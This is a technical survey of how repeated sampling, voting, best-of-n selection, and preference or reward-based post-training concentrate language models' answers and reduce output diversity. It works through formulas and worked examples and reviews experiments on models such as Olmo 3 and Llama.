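Predicting coverage far beyond the number of runs sampled is risky. In *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025) warn that early results can follow one power law and later results another. Suppose the share of problems unsolved after k runs is 0.5/k + 0.02/k^0.2. The first term dominates at the start, so a power law fitted to the results for 1 and 10 runs would predict that about 0.01% of problems remain unsolved after 10,000 runs. The true figure would be 0.3%, about 30 times as high.

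Kazdan and colleagues instead estimate how p varies across problems, using a flexible family of curves called beta distributions, and calculate pass@k from that. They also draw more samples for the problems that look hardest. In their tests, this predicted coverage better than earlier methods did. But under a beta distribution, every problem has some chance of success, so predicted coverage approaches 100% as the number of samples grows. A problem with no successes so far could have a p of one in a million or, with a top-p cutoff, exactly zero.

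### Voting can make a wrong default certain

Majority voting, also called self-consistency, returns the most frequent answer even when no answer has a majority.

Suppose a model gives one particular wrong answer in 50% of runs and the right answer in 30%, with the remaining 20% scattered over many other answers:

| Runs | At least one right answer | Vote returns the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
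| 10 | 97% | 24% |
| 100 | practically 100% | 1% |

As the number of runs grows, the observed shares settle near 50% and 30%, so the wrong answer wins almost every time. Wu, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Inference Scaling Laws*, proved that voting accuracy on a set of problems converges exponentially fast to the share of problems whose most probable answer is correct. Once accuracy is near that limit, more samples help little.

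The right answer can win with less than half the votes, because the wrong answers can split the rest. In the batches that Bay and Yearick analysed, the small Llama model answered 500 mathematics problems 256 times each. More than half of the answers were correct on only 20% of the problems, but voting picked the right answer on 45%. At least one answer was correct on 88%.

Voting can also raise average accuracy while lowering accuracy on most problems. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) tested two small models on 198 hard science problems. Voting raised their average accuracy from 34.2% to 36.9% and from 27.3% to 31.3%, but reduced accuracy on 56.6% and 65.7% of the problems. This is possible because a few large gains can outweigh many smaller losses. If the right answer has a probability of 20% but isn't the most common, voting over many samples pushes accuracy on that problem from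 20% toward zero. If the right answer has a probability of 40% and is the most common, accuracy rises from 40% toward 100%.

Voting corrects a model's errors more easily when they are scattered across different answers than when they are concentrated on a few. In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, Althoubi (2026) tested two Qwen3 models, each with reasoning on and off, so that each model's weights were the same in both modes. On all five benchmarks, two wrong answers to the same problem were more likely to match with reasoning on. For the larger model on one set of mathematics problems, the chance rose from 30% to 49%. But reasoning also made errors much rarer. On average, the share of problems on which fewer than half the answers were correct fell from 37% to 14%.

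A scorer can help by giving better answers more weight. Wu and colleagues proved that weighted voting converges on the answer with the largest product of probability and average score. In the 50/30 example, the right answer wins only if its average score is more than 5/3 times the wrong answer's. Average scores of 0.6 for the right answer and 0.5 for the wrong one wouldn't be enough, even though they rank the two correctly.

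### Choosing the highest-scoring sample

Best-of-n sampling draws n answers and returns the one with the highest score. It ignores how often each answer appears, so a single higher-scoring answer can beat hundreds of copies of the default. But that answer still has to appear in the sample. If its probability in one run is p, its chance of appearing in n runs is at most n × p, so best-of-n makes an answer at most n times as likely to be returned. With n = 1,000, a one-in-a-million answer has at most a 0.1% chance of being returned.

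There is also a limit on how far the distribution as a whole can move. Researchers measure the change with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average of log(new probability / old probability) over answers drawn from the new distribution. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved this upper limit:

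KL ≤ log n − (n − 1)/n

At n = 1,000 the limit is 6.9 − 1.0, or about 5.9 nats. At that limit, the chosen answers are about 370 times as likely as before, on a geometric average. Each further tenfold increase in n adds only about 2.3 nats.

The formula comes from ranking answers by score. Let u be the share of the model's draws that score no higher than a given answer. For a single draw, u is spread almost evenly between 0 and 1 if no single answer has much probability. The best of n draws has a u below a given value only if all n draws do, so its u has density n·uⁿ⁻¹. The average of log(n·uⁿ⁻¹) under that density is log n − (n − 1)/n.

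Earlier papers had treated this formula as the exact divergence. Beirami and colleagues showed that it is nearly exact only when every answer is so rare that n draws are unlikely to contain duplicates. If a model gives only two answers, each half the time, best-of-n can at most double the better one's probability, so the true divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats, however large n is. The proof also assumes independent draws and a scorer that never gives two different answers the same score.

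A large KL divergence doesn't mean the answers have improved, because the scorer may score wrong answers higher than right ones. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) proved in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* that best-of-n with an imperfect scorer can get worse once n passes a certain point. A larger sample is more likely to include a bad answer that the scorer overrates. In one of their experiments on school mathematics, accuracy rose with n and then fell.

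They also showed that rare good answers are harder to recognise as well as harder to draw. Suppose the only good answer has probability p and the scorer's typical error over the model's own draws is ε. In the worst case, when p is small, every selection method falls short of the best possible quality by at least about ε/(4√p). With quality on a scale from 0 to 1 and an error of 0.01, the loss is at least about 0.08 for p = 0.001 and 0.25 for p = 0.0001. Rare answers contribute little to the scorer's average error, so a scorer can look accurate overall and still misjudge them badly.

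Even a pass-or-fail test can have this problem. If each sample is correct with probability p = 0.0001 and the test wrongly passes one in a thousand incorrect answers, only about 9% of the answers that pass are correct. Drawing more samples produces more passes but doesn't raise that percentage.

### Quantities that only experiments can supply

These formulas take p as given and don't determine its value for a real model. In *The Coverage Principle*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) proved that best-of-N with a perfect scorer succeeds only if the model gives good answers enough probability relative to N. They note that the relevant quantity generally can't be measured, because it depends on an unknown distribution of good answers. A model's average error in predicting text isn't a safe substitute, because in their experiments on a graph problem, good answers sometimes became harder to reach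 by sampling even as the model's distribution kept getting closer, on average, to the training distribution.

A count of distinct answers also depends on what makes two answers different. Two programs that differ only in variable names are different texts but the same solution. d'Aliberti and colleagues built tasks in which a program checks whether an answer is correct and identifies which solution it represents. On several of these tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol still found far fewer solutions in 512 runs per problem than the researchers knew existed. Essays and business ideas have no comparable test, so researchers have to decide which of a thousand samples are different ideas and which are rewordings.

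## Why training on preferences and rewards concentrates answers

The number of runs needed to reach an answer depends on its probability in a single run, p, which training determines. Preference tuning and RLVR push a model towards answers that earn a high reward, and developers usually also penalise the model for moving far from its starting point. Together, the rewards and the penalty determine exactly which output distribution scores best. That distribution is often much narrower than the original, even when raters only slightly prefer one answer to another.

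### The best trade-off between reward and penalty

For a single prompt, let p_ref(y) be the probability of answer y under the reference model, which is usually the model as it was before this stage of training. Let r(y) be the reward for that answer. Training looks for the distribution p that maximises:

(average reward under p) − β × KL(p ‖ p_ref)

Here the KL divergence is the average of log(p(y)/p_ref(y)) over answers y drawn from p, and the positive number β sets the weight of the penalty.

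At the optimum, moving a little probability from one answer to another can't improve the total. Extra probability on answer y changes the total at a rate of r(y) − β log(p(y)/p_ref(y)) − β, so this rate must be the same for every answer. Setting it equal to a constant and solving for p(y) gives:

p*(y) = p_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Here p* is the optimal distribution, and Z is the number that makes its probabilities add up to one. Statisticians call p* an exponential tilt of the reference distribution. DPO has the same optimum in theory, so the formula applies to both RLHF and DPO.

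Z cancels out when comparing two answers:

p*(A)/p*(B) = p_ref(A)/p_ref(B) × exp((r(A) − r(B))/β)

A small β therefore turns a small difference in reward into a very large difference in probability. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, give the example of two answers that are equally likely under the reference model but differ in reward by 0.1. With β = 0.001, which they describe as a common setting, the answer with the higher reward becomes 2.6 × 10⁴³ times as likely as the other.

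The KL penalty does little to protect variety because it can be small even when the model loses all its variety. Suppose the reference model spreads its probability evenly over 1,000 answers. A trained model that always gives the same one of them has a KL divergence from the reference of log 1,000, or about 6.9 nats. With β = 0.01, the penalty is 0.069, so always giving an answer whose reward is 0.07 above the average scores higher than keeping the even spread.

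### How a 60% preference becomes a 98% answer

In RLHF, the rewards come from comparisons. Developers usually assume that raters prefer A to B with probability exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))), the Bradley–Terry model. If 60% of people prefer A, a perfectly fitted reward model makes exp(r(A)) 0.6/0.4 = 1.5 times exp(r(B)). The optimal policy raises this ratio to the power 1/β.

Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, derived this result and noted that β is typically between 0.01 and 0.1. If the reference model gives A and B equally often, a 60% preference leads to these shares:

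| β | Share of A | Average runs until B appears |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 2.5 |
| 0.5 | 69% | 3.3 |
| 0.1 | 98% | 59 |
| 0.01 | practically 100% | 4 × 10¹⁷ |

With β = 1, the trained model reproduces the raters' split only because the reference model gave A and B equally often. If the reference model had given B 90% of the time, the trained model would give A 14% of the time at β = 1.

The same happens with more than two options. Slocum and colleagues imagine a survey on the best way to reduce income inequality, in which 55% choose a higher minimum wage and the other three options get 20%, 15% and 10%. With β = 0.1 and a reference model that gives all four options equal probability, the tuned model would recommend a higher minimum wage in 99.996% of runs.

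For problems with a verifier, the harm is that repeated sampling may rarely produce a solution that works. Slocum and colleagues describe a hard geometry problem where 60% of the preferred solutions use classical constructions and 40% use coordinates. If only coordinates work, a model that tries them in 40% of runs will soon succeed. Tuning with β = 0.1 would reduce that share to about one run in 59.

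*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that a KL penalty prevents mode collapse, in the sense that every answer the reference model could give keeps some probability. This is true but of little practical use, because the probability can be so small that an answer takes 4 × 10¹⁷ runs to appear.

Some of this concentration is intended, because raters make mistakes that developers don't want a model to copy. In HH-RLHF, a preference dataset that Slocum and colleagues used, raters disagreed in 37% of cases, and much of this is thought to be random error. If it were all random error by equally reliable raters, each would pick the worse answer about a quarter of the time. At β = 1 a model would make the same error at the same rate, while at β = 0.1 it would give the worse answer about once in 77,000 runs. But a 60% preference looks the same in the data whether the other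 40% of raters made a mistake or hold a different opinion.

Slocum and colleagues blame the KL penalty for the loss of diversity, although weakening the penalty reduces diversity further. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Diverse Preference Optimization* that with no penalty, always giving the same one of several equally rewarded answers is optimal. Slocum and colleagues object that a single weight, β, controls both parts of the penalty. One part favours a spread-out distribution, and the other favours answers that were likely under the reference model. Raising β to protect variety therefore also preserves more of the reference model's bad answers.

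### When raters prefer familiar text

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Verbalized Sampling* that, besides judging an answer's content, raters favour text that feels familiar, a tendency they call typicality bias. They base this on psychological research which found that people tend to like things they have seen before and to trust text that is easy to read.

A base model's probability for a text is a rough measure of how familiar it is. Zhang and colleagues therefore split the reward into true quality and a bonus for familiarity:

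r(y) = r_true(y) + α log p_ref(y)

A positive α means that raters favour familiar text. In the formula for the optimum, the bonus becomes exp(α log p_ref(y)/β), which is p_ref(y) raised to the power α/β. Multiplying it by the p_ref(y) already in the formula gives:

p*(y) ∝ p_ref(y)^(1 + α/β) × exp(r_true(y)/β)

Among answers of equal quality, tuning thus raises the reference probabilities to a power above one and rescales them. This is like lowering the temperature, but for whole answers instead of single tokens. With α = 0.4 and β = 0.1, the power is 5, and tuning changes the probability ratio of two equally good answers from 60:40 to about 88:12.

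To test whether α is positive, Zhang and colleagues took 6,874 pairs of answers from HelpSteer, a dataset with separate ratings for correctness and helpfulness. Both answers in a pair had the same correctness rating. The answer with the higher probability under a base model tended to be rated more helpful, and they estimated α at 0.57 using one base model and 0.65 using another.

These estimates can't be plugged directly into the formula. As *Verbalized Sampling* explains in its appendix, they come from the average log probability per token, while the derivation uses the log probability of the whole answer. For answers of 100 tokens, the matching α would be 100 times smaller. With β = 0.1, the power would then be about 1.06 instead of 6.7.

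The effect could still be large, because the probabilities of long texts differ greatly. In the HelpSteer data, when one answer's average log probability was one standard deviation higher than the other's, its odds of getting the higher helpfulness rating were multiplied by at least 1.42, which raises an even chance to about 59%. If a reward model learned exactly this preference, tuning with β = 0.1 would multiply the probability of the more typical answer, relative to the other, by about 33.

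Equally correct answers can differ in quality, however. A clearer answer may be both more probable and more helpful, so some of the measured bias could reflect real differences in quality. If some of it is a real bias, collecting more ratings won't remove it. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) notes that even a perfectly estimated reward would preserve that bias, because the reward model would have learned the raters' taste correctly.

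### Several correct answers with the same reward

In RLVR, a correct answer usually earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0. If two answers have equal rewards, the exponential factor in the ratio formula is 1, so the answers keep the ratio they had under the reference model. GX-Chen and colleagues stress that this holds for every value of β. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a problem has two correct answers, X and Y:

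| Answer | Reference model | Optimum, β = 1 | Optimum, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| X (correct) | 9% | 21% | 90% |
| Y (correct) | 1% | 2% | 10% |
| Wrong answers | 90% | 77% | 0.04% |

GX-Chen and colleagues count a distribution as collapsed unless all high-reward answers have high probability. By that standard, the optimum in the last column has collapsed. But training hasn't made the correct answers any less varied, since X was nine times as common as Y from the start. The effective number of correct answers is 1.2 in every column, and Y has become ten times as likely. The overall distribution narrows only because training removes wrong answers, as it is meant to.

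When rewards differ, β determines whether the most likely answer is the one with the higher reward or the one the reference model favors. GX-Chen and colleagues give an example with rewards of 0.75 and 1, in which the lower-reward answer is about 6.7 times as likely under the reference model. That answer remains more likely if β is above about 0.13, and the higher-reward answer becomes more likely if β is below that.

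In their experiments, training concentrated the answers more than the formula predicts. They asked Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, to pick 1 or 2 at random, and rewarded both answers equally. Across several values of β and several random seeds, the model ended up giving only one of the numbers in all but one of the standard runs. Most of these runs settled on 1, which was more likely before training. The optimum would have kept the original ratio between the two answers, so something in the training process must have removed the other answer.

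One proposed explanation is the divergence that training minimises. Maximising reward with the usual KL penalty is equivalent to minimising the reverse KL, KL(p ‖ p*), where p is the model's distribution and p* is the target distribution. The reverse KL averages over the model's own answers, so it heavily penalises answers that are rare in the target but only lightly penalises leaving out some of the target's common ones. Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2026) argue in *Whatever Remains Must Be True* that this makes models concentrate on some high-probability parts of the target and neglect others. *The Choice of Divergence* (2026) also calls the divergence a neglected factor in the loss of diversity.

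GX-Chen and colleagues doubt that reverse KL is the main reason answers lose variety. They show that when reverse KL is used to fit a target with two peaks, a curve with a single peak covers only one of them, but a flexible distribution can match both. Language models are very flexible, so in their view the main problem is a narrow target. Their own experiment with 1 and 2 fits this view poorly, because its target is no more lopsided than the starting model. Both explanations may be right, since a narrow target and a failure to reach it can each reduce variety.

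### How an early favourite takes over

On-policy training uses answers sampled from the model during training. Answers that are already common appear more often in these samples, so they have more chances to be rewarded.

Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, analysed this in a simplified model in which each answer has its own adjustable score and training follows the exact average update, with no KL penalty. Let pᵢ be the current probability of answer i and aᵢ its advantage, meaning its reward minus the average reward. Then for any two answers i and j:

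rate of change of log(pᵢ/pⱼ) = pᵢaᵢ − pⱼaⱼ

If both answers are correct, their advantages are equal, and the more common one gains on the other only because it is more common. This increases the difference between the two answers' products of probability and advantage, so the gap widens further.

Suppose two correct answers start at 30% and 10%, and wrong answers make up the other 60%. The average reward is 0.4, so both correct answers have an advantage of 0.6. The update is 0.18 for the common answer and 0.06 for the rare one. At first both become more likely at the expense of the wrong answers. The rare one peaks at about 12% and then declines. Following the equation until only 1% of answers are wrong gives a very different result from the optimum with a KL penalty:

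| Answer | Start | Simplified training | Optimum with KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| First correct answer | 30% | 95% | 74% |
| Second correct answer | 10% | 4% | 25% |
| Wrong answers | 60% | 1% | 1% |

Sinha and colleagues call collapse inevitable when training maximises the average reward, but training may end before one of two equally good answers disappears. As wrong answers disappear, the average reward approaches 1 and the advantages of correct answers approach zero, so the probabilities of equally good answers drift apart much more slowly. A KL penalty also pulls these probabilities back towards their ratio in the reference model, though a weak penalty may take a long time to do so.

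In practice, training uses small samples, which adds another problem for rare answers. In group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common method for RLVR, the model produces a group of answers to each prompt and the method compares each reward with the group's average. With groups of eight, an answer with 1% probability is missing from 92% of groups, and one with 0.1% probability is missing from 99%. A missing correct answer can't earn any reward, and the correct answers that do appear gain probability partly at its expense. If every answer in the group is correct, none beats the average, so the rewards provide no signal that could restore a rare correct answer.

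Sinha and colleagues saw this kind of collapse in a small test without a language model. They used GRPO to train a program that moved around a two-dimensional grid with four equally rewarding regions. The program mostly ended up in one of them, even though they had added a bonus for varied behaviour.

Lanchantin and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to write descriptions of random people. Diversity fell more when DPO used answers the model generated during training than when it used a fixed set collected beforehand. This fits the feedback loop, because a model whose answers become less varied then trains on less varied data. But they trained on a single prompt, which may have made the effect unusually strong.

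An earlier online post, *Mode collapse in RL may be fueled by the update equation*, made a similar argument. It proposed an update rule that gives an action a finite total amount of reinforcement, however often the model repeats it.

### Why the formulas can't predict the size of the effect

The formulas describe ideal cases. GX-Chen and colleagues say that their theory mainly concerns the final optimum, and developers often stop training well before a model gets there. The factor of 10⁴³ is therefore a property of the objective rather than a prediction about any real model. Training on one answer also changes the probabilities of others, because they all depend on the same model weights. This could raise or lower the probability of a rare answer that resembles a common one.

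The strength of the penalty depends on the scale of the rewards as well as on β. Doubling every reward has the same effect on the optimum as halving β, so β = 0.1 can mean a strong penalty in one project and a weak one in another. A reward model trained on limited data will also score some answers wrongly, and the tilt magnifies those errors along with the real preferences.

Developers also combine several objectives and stages, such as DPO followed by RLVR in Olmo 3 Think. If each stage uses the previous stage's model as its reference and reaches its optimum, the tilts multiply. RLVR would then preserve any imbalance between correct answers that DPO introduced. But a later stage can reward answers that an earlier one made rare, so the combined effect could be smaller than that of any single stage.

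Slightly unequal ratings, typicality bias and on-policy feedback could each produce a concentrated default like those in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, so we can't tell from the default alone which mechanism produced it.

The formula doesn't apply to supervised fine-tuning, which involves no reward. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* reports that models can be less or more varied than the target data, depending on the model and the dataset. Fine-tuning could bring them closer to the target's variety in either case.

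## Experiments comparing models before and after tuning

Researchers can measure how much variety tuning removes by giving the same prompts to checkpoints from before and after a stage of training. The result depends heavily on which earlier checkpoint they choose. Losing variety also matters less if the lost answers were wrong.

### An early comparison on summaries

Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, trained a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model to summarise Reddit posts. One version learned from example summaries through supervised fine-tuning (SFT). A second version started from the first and was trained further with RLHF. Each version then wrote 16 summaries for each of 500 posts.

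Two summaries can use different words and still mean the same thing, so Kirk and colleagues measured variety in three ways:

- **Wording:** the number of distinct word sequences, corrected for length.
- **Meaning:** the average distance between embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that a separate model computes for a text, and texts with similar meanings get similar numbers.
- **Logic:** how often a classifier finds that sentences from two summaries contradict or imply each other.

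The RLHF summaries of a given post were much less varied in wording and meaning than the SFT summaries, but about equally varied in logic. Among summaries of different posts, the gap in wording and meaning was much smaller.

RLHF also improved quality. With GPT-4 as the judge, RLHF summaries beat human-written ones more often than SFT summaries did, including on news articles, which neither model had seen in training. In a second task, instruction following, the RLHF model performed much better on unfamiliar multi-step requests. Kirk and colleagues conclude that generalisation trades off against diversity. But diversity fell most clearly in summarisation, while generalisation improved most clearly in instruction following, where early tests found no meaningful difference in diversity. The researchers suspect that their measures work poorly on long answers.

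Strengthening the KL penalty to restore variety reduced both quality and variety. A strong enough penalty should in theory bring back the SFT model's variety, so training probably ended some way from the theoretical optimum.

This comparison starts from the SFT model, so it can't show what supervised fine-tuning had already removed. *Attributing Model Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* (2024) measured each step separately and found that supervised and reward-based tuning have different effects on the variety of next-token predictions and of whole outputs.

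### Random numbers, games and poems

In *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, West and Potts (2025) compared Meta's Llama-3.1 base models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, with four tuned versions of each. One was Meta's Llama-Instruct. The other three came from Tulu, an open training recipe, and were taken after SFT, after DPO and after the full recipe, which adds reinforcement learning.

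When asked for a random integer from 0 to 10, the base models spread their answers fairly evenly over 1,500 runs. The tuned versions strongly favoured 7, and their answers were roughly ten or more times as far from an even spread. The base models also gave 7 slightly more often than any other number, so tuning seems to have amplified an existing preference. Every 70-billion-parameter version spread its answers less evenly than its smaller counterpart.

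The result changed when the models wrote ten random numbers in one answer. The three larger Tulu versions then used the numbers more evenly than the base model did, partly because they avoided repeats. Lists drawn fairly or written by the base models most often contained three repeats, while the tuned versions' lists most often contained none.

West and Potts then had the models play two games in which a predictable player loses. In hide-and-seek, the model chose one of seven hiding places and the opponent searched one. The opponent was a program that could read the model's probabilities and respond to its likeliest move. The net scores below are the percentage of rounds won minus the percentage lost, for the 70-billion versions:

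| Player | Rock-paper-scissors | Hide-and-seek |
|---|---|---|
| Perfectly random player | 0 | 71 |
| Base model | −15 | 51 |
| Tulu, SFT | −21 | 6 |
| Tulu, DPO | −34 | −30 |
| Tulu, full recipe | −34 | −34 |
| Llama-Instruct | −50 | −38 |

An ordinary opponent can't see these probabilities, so the scores overstate the practical disadvantage. They still show that SFT alone can make a model much more predictable, at least in hide-and-seek.

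The poetry test was small. Crowdworkers compared four-line poems by the base model and two tuned versions, five from each model on each of four topics. The base model wrote the most original poem on every topic, the most preferred overall on one topic, and the most pleasant on none. Preference rose with pleasantness (rank correlation 0.34) but not with originality (−0.08). Tuning on such preferences would therefore favour pleasant poems, even if readers could tell which ones were more original.

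### Where Olmo 3 loses its variety

The most detailed comparison so far uses the published checkpoints of Olmo 3. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) tested 13 of them, all with 7 billion parameters. They drew 16 answers per prompt on 15 tasks, including summaries, code, mathematics, stories and contested questions of value. For models that reason before answering, they compared only the final answers.

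Their main measure is the average distance between embeddings, as in the earlier study of summaries. The table shows how each stage changed it, in percentage points of the base model's level:

| Olmo 3 variant | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero (average of six) | not used | not used | −7 | 93% |

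Think and Instruct end up at a similar level, but Think loses almost everything during SFT. Karouzos and colleagues attribute this to the training data. Think learned from 2.3 million reasoning examples written by only two models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, whereas Instruct's examples came from more sources.

The comparison is less clean than it looks in the table, because Instruct's SFT stage started from the Think model after that model's own SFT. Variety therefore fell from 100% to 38% in Think's SFT, rose to 62% in Instruct's SFT, and fell to 39% after DPO. The rise is evidence that SFT can increase the variety of a model's answers as well as reduce it. But Instruct's data differed in more than the number of sources (it also left out the reasoning, for example), so the experiment can't establish that the number of sources caused the rise.

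DPO removed about a tenth of the variety that earlier stages had left in Think, and more than a third of what they had left in Instruct. A stage's measured effect thus depends on what earlier stages have done, so it makes little sense to rank the methods by how much variety they remove without knowing their order.

The 93% for RL-Zero, which applies reinforcement learning directly to the base model, needs a similar caveat because most of these variants also changed little in quality. On GSM8K, a set of school math problems, four of them and two longer-trained variants answered 50 to 61% correctly on a single attempt, compared with 56% for the base model and 93% for Think. One exception was a variant trained for longer on code. It raised the pass rate on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, from 1.6% to 66.5% without reducing the overall variety of its answers.

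The tuned models' answers often became more varied in wording but more alike in meaning, so a check for repeated phrases alone would have missed the convergence. For stories, Think's score for variety of wording rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while the distance between embeddings fell from 0.54 to 0.20. On a related measure of the effective number of different answers, 16 stories from the base model counted as 6.9, and 16 from Think counted as 2.6.

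### Fewer mistakes or fewer good alternatives

A drop in measured variety after tuning can be an improvement. Some of a base model's variety comes from wrong answers and text that ignores the question. A tuned model may also fit several views into one long answer, so its answers resemble one another even though each includes more views.

Karouzos and colleagues separated the two effects on six tasks where a program can check the answers. They measured the spread among all answers and among correct ones, for problems with at least two correct answers. If tuning only removed mistakes, the spread among correct answers would stay the same. The table compares the base model with the final Instruct model on five of the tasks. Its last column divides the drop among correct answers by the drop among all answers.

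| Task | All answers | Correct answers only | Share of drop that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions with checkable rules (IFEval) | 0.349 → 0.154 | 0.333 → 0.155 | 91% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 0.172 → 0.078 | 0.135 → 0.074 | 65% |
| Short programs (MBPP) | 0.291 → 0.069 | 0.196 → 0.058 | 62% |
| Geometry (MATH) | 0.198 → 0.101 | 0.145 → 0.087 | 60% |
| Programs from descriptions (HumanEval) | 0.411 → 0.093 | 0.123 → 0.091 | 10% |

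On four of these tasks, most of the drop remains after removing the mistakes, so the objection explains only part of the drop. HumanEval is an exception, but the base model is so rarely right there that its figure for correct programs is based on few problems. Karouzos and colleagues' own summary gives broadly similar shares except on MBPP, where the share is only 38%, so the MBPP result needs caution.

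The method also has a bias that is hard to remove, because a tuned model solves harder problems than the base model does, and the two averages for correct answers therefore cover different sets of problems. The table would overstate the narrowing if harder problems have fewer workable solutions, and understate it if they allow more varied ones.

The lost variety can limit how much voting improves accuracy. Majority voting over 16 answers raised the base model's score on GSM8K by 24 percentage points and Think's by 0.4, although Think had little room to improve. A fairer comparison uses two models that were each right about 49% of the time on algebra problems. Voting added 15 points for an RL-Zero model and 7 for Think with its reasoning switched off, whose correct answers were about half as varied as the RL-Zero model's.

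No such check exists for stories. GPT-4.1 mini, used as a judge, rated Think's stories above the base model's in about 97% of comparisons. Some of the lost variety was therefore probably bad writing, but the data can't show how much.

### Turning off the reasoning

Karouzos and colleagues tested whether Think's answers are alike because it reasons its way to the same conclusion each time. They inserted an empty reasoning section at the start of the reply, which made the model answer without reasoning first. They report that this did not make its answers more varied, and conclude that the loss of variety comes from the model's weights.

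Their detailed results support this for most tasks but not for summaries:

| Task | Base model | Think | Think without reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contested questions (PRISM) | 0.408 | 0.091 | 0.102 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 0.172 | 0.051 | 0.052 |
| News summaries (CNN/DailyMail) | 0.279 | 0.091 | 0.220 |
| Reddit summaries (TL;DR) | 0.353 | 0.161 | 0.323 |

Variety roughly doubled for both kinds of summary and almost reached the base model's level for Reddit posts. But the judge preferred only 50% of the news summaries to a reference summary, down from 98%, so much of the regained variety may consist of worse summaries.

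The mathematics row shows a weakness of embeddings. Without reasoning, Think's accuracy on GSM8K fell by 18 percentage points, yet the embedding distance between its answers hardly changed. The contradiction classifier's score rose from 0.70 to 0.87. Two solutions that differ only in the final number can look almost identical to an embedding model, even though one is right and the other wrong. Embedding distances can also miss a change of position on a contested question if both answers use similar language.

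### Models that are too varied

Nobody designed the spread of a base model's answers, so it is a questionable standard for how much answers should vary. Some researchers compare models with people instead. The Kempner Institute's *Alignment Reduces Conceptual Diversity of Language Models* describes tests in which simulated people associated words with colours. Models tuned on preferences generally varied less than their counterparts without this tuning, but no model varied as much as real people.

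Results differ on other tasks. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) compares models with human answers using the collision probability, the chance that two independent answers to the same prompt match. The effective number of answers is 1 divided by this probability. The ratio of the model's collision probability to the human one is 1 when their answers are equally varied. At 2, the model has half as many effective answers as people do, and below 1, its answers are more varied than theirs.

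The experiments used four small models from the Gemma and Qwen families, with about 2 to 4 billion parameters. In the first test, the models answered questions from three large opinion surveys in the role of members of particular demographic groups. Three models had median ratios between 1.6 and 2.9. The fourth, Qwen3.5-2B, started close to the human level.

In the second test, the models wrote programs for 2,647 problems with known human solutions. Whole programs rarely match exactly, so the researchers measured how similar their structures were. Both Gemma models were less varied than human programmers, while both Qwen models were more varied, with median ratios from 0.74 to 1.64 across the four. The human programs had all passed the tests, but the models' programs only had to be valid Python, so some of Qwen's extra variety could come from mistakes.

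Supervised fine-tuning on human answers moved the models towards the human level of variety, whether they started above or below it. In the surveys, every model's median ratio was within 10% of 1 after roughly 3,000 examples. But a little training could widen the gap at first. On one survey, Qwen3.5-2B's ratio rose to 2.22, meaning that it had less than half the human variety, before falling.

A formula in the same work helps explain this. Let p be the human distribution and q the distribution of a model trained on a random sample of human answers. If the bias b is the average of q over many such samples minus p, then:

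average collision of q − collision of p = variance of q + Σb² + 2Σpb

The variance of q, summed over all answers, and the squared bias are never negative, so random errors from a small sample tend to make a model's answers too concentrated. The last term is negative if the model gives too little probability to answers that are common among people, and it can be large enough to make the model's answers too varied. All three terms vanish as q approaches p, and the two collision probabilities can differ by at most the square root of KL(p ‖ q). If people choose evenly among four answers and this divergence is 0.01, the model's effective number of answers must be between about 2.9 and 6.7.

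These results count against the idea that fine-tuning always reduces the variety of a model's answers. They are consistent with the Olmo 3 data, where SFT on broader examples restored some of the variety that an earlier SFT stage had removed. But all four models had already been instruction-tuned, so the experiments don't show how that stage changed the base models. A matching ratio also doesn't guarantee matching opinions, because a model's answers can vary as much as people's do and still favour different opinions.

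### When a narrow default becomes hard to override

A narrow range of default answers does little harm if users can easily steer the model to another view. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer, 2026) tested whether tuning also makes models harder to steer.

They used questions about everyday decisions in which two reasonable actions express opposite cultural values, such as individualism and collectivism. There were six such pairs of values. For each pair, they trained one copy of a model towards each side, which made 12 training runs per model. They applied SFT to GPT-4.1 mini, Llama-3.1 and Gemma-4, and also DPO to the first and RLHF to the second. At many points during training, they asked new questions in two ways:

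- With a neutral prompt, they recorded which side the model chose by default.
- With a prompt that described one of the two values and told the model to follow it, they tested steerability. A model passed on a question only if it could follow both sides.

Under SFT, the models came to choose the trained side on nearly every new question well before the end of the first pass through the training data. This happened even when a model had originally favored the other side, and also on topics that the training data left out.

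Steerability declined later. At the start, the models could take either side when instructed, but with more training they increasingly chose the trained side whatever the instruction. A weaker KL penalty made the decline worse in both RLHF and DPO. The decline came later when the models answered in their own words than when they chose between two options. Some checkpoints could still argue for the untrained side after they had stopped choosing it in multiple-choice questions.

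Because of the delay, the models had a very narrow default for a period but could still follow the opposite view. A developer who measured only the default couldn't tell this period from the later one, when they could no longer be steered.

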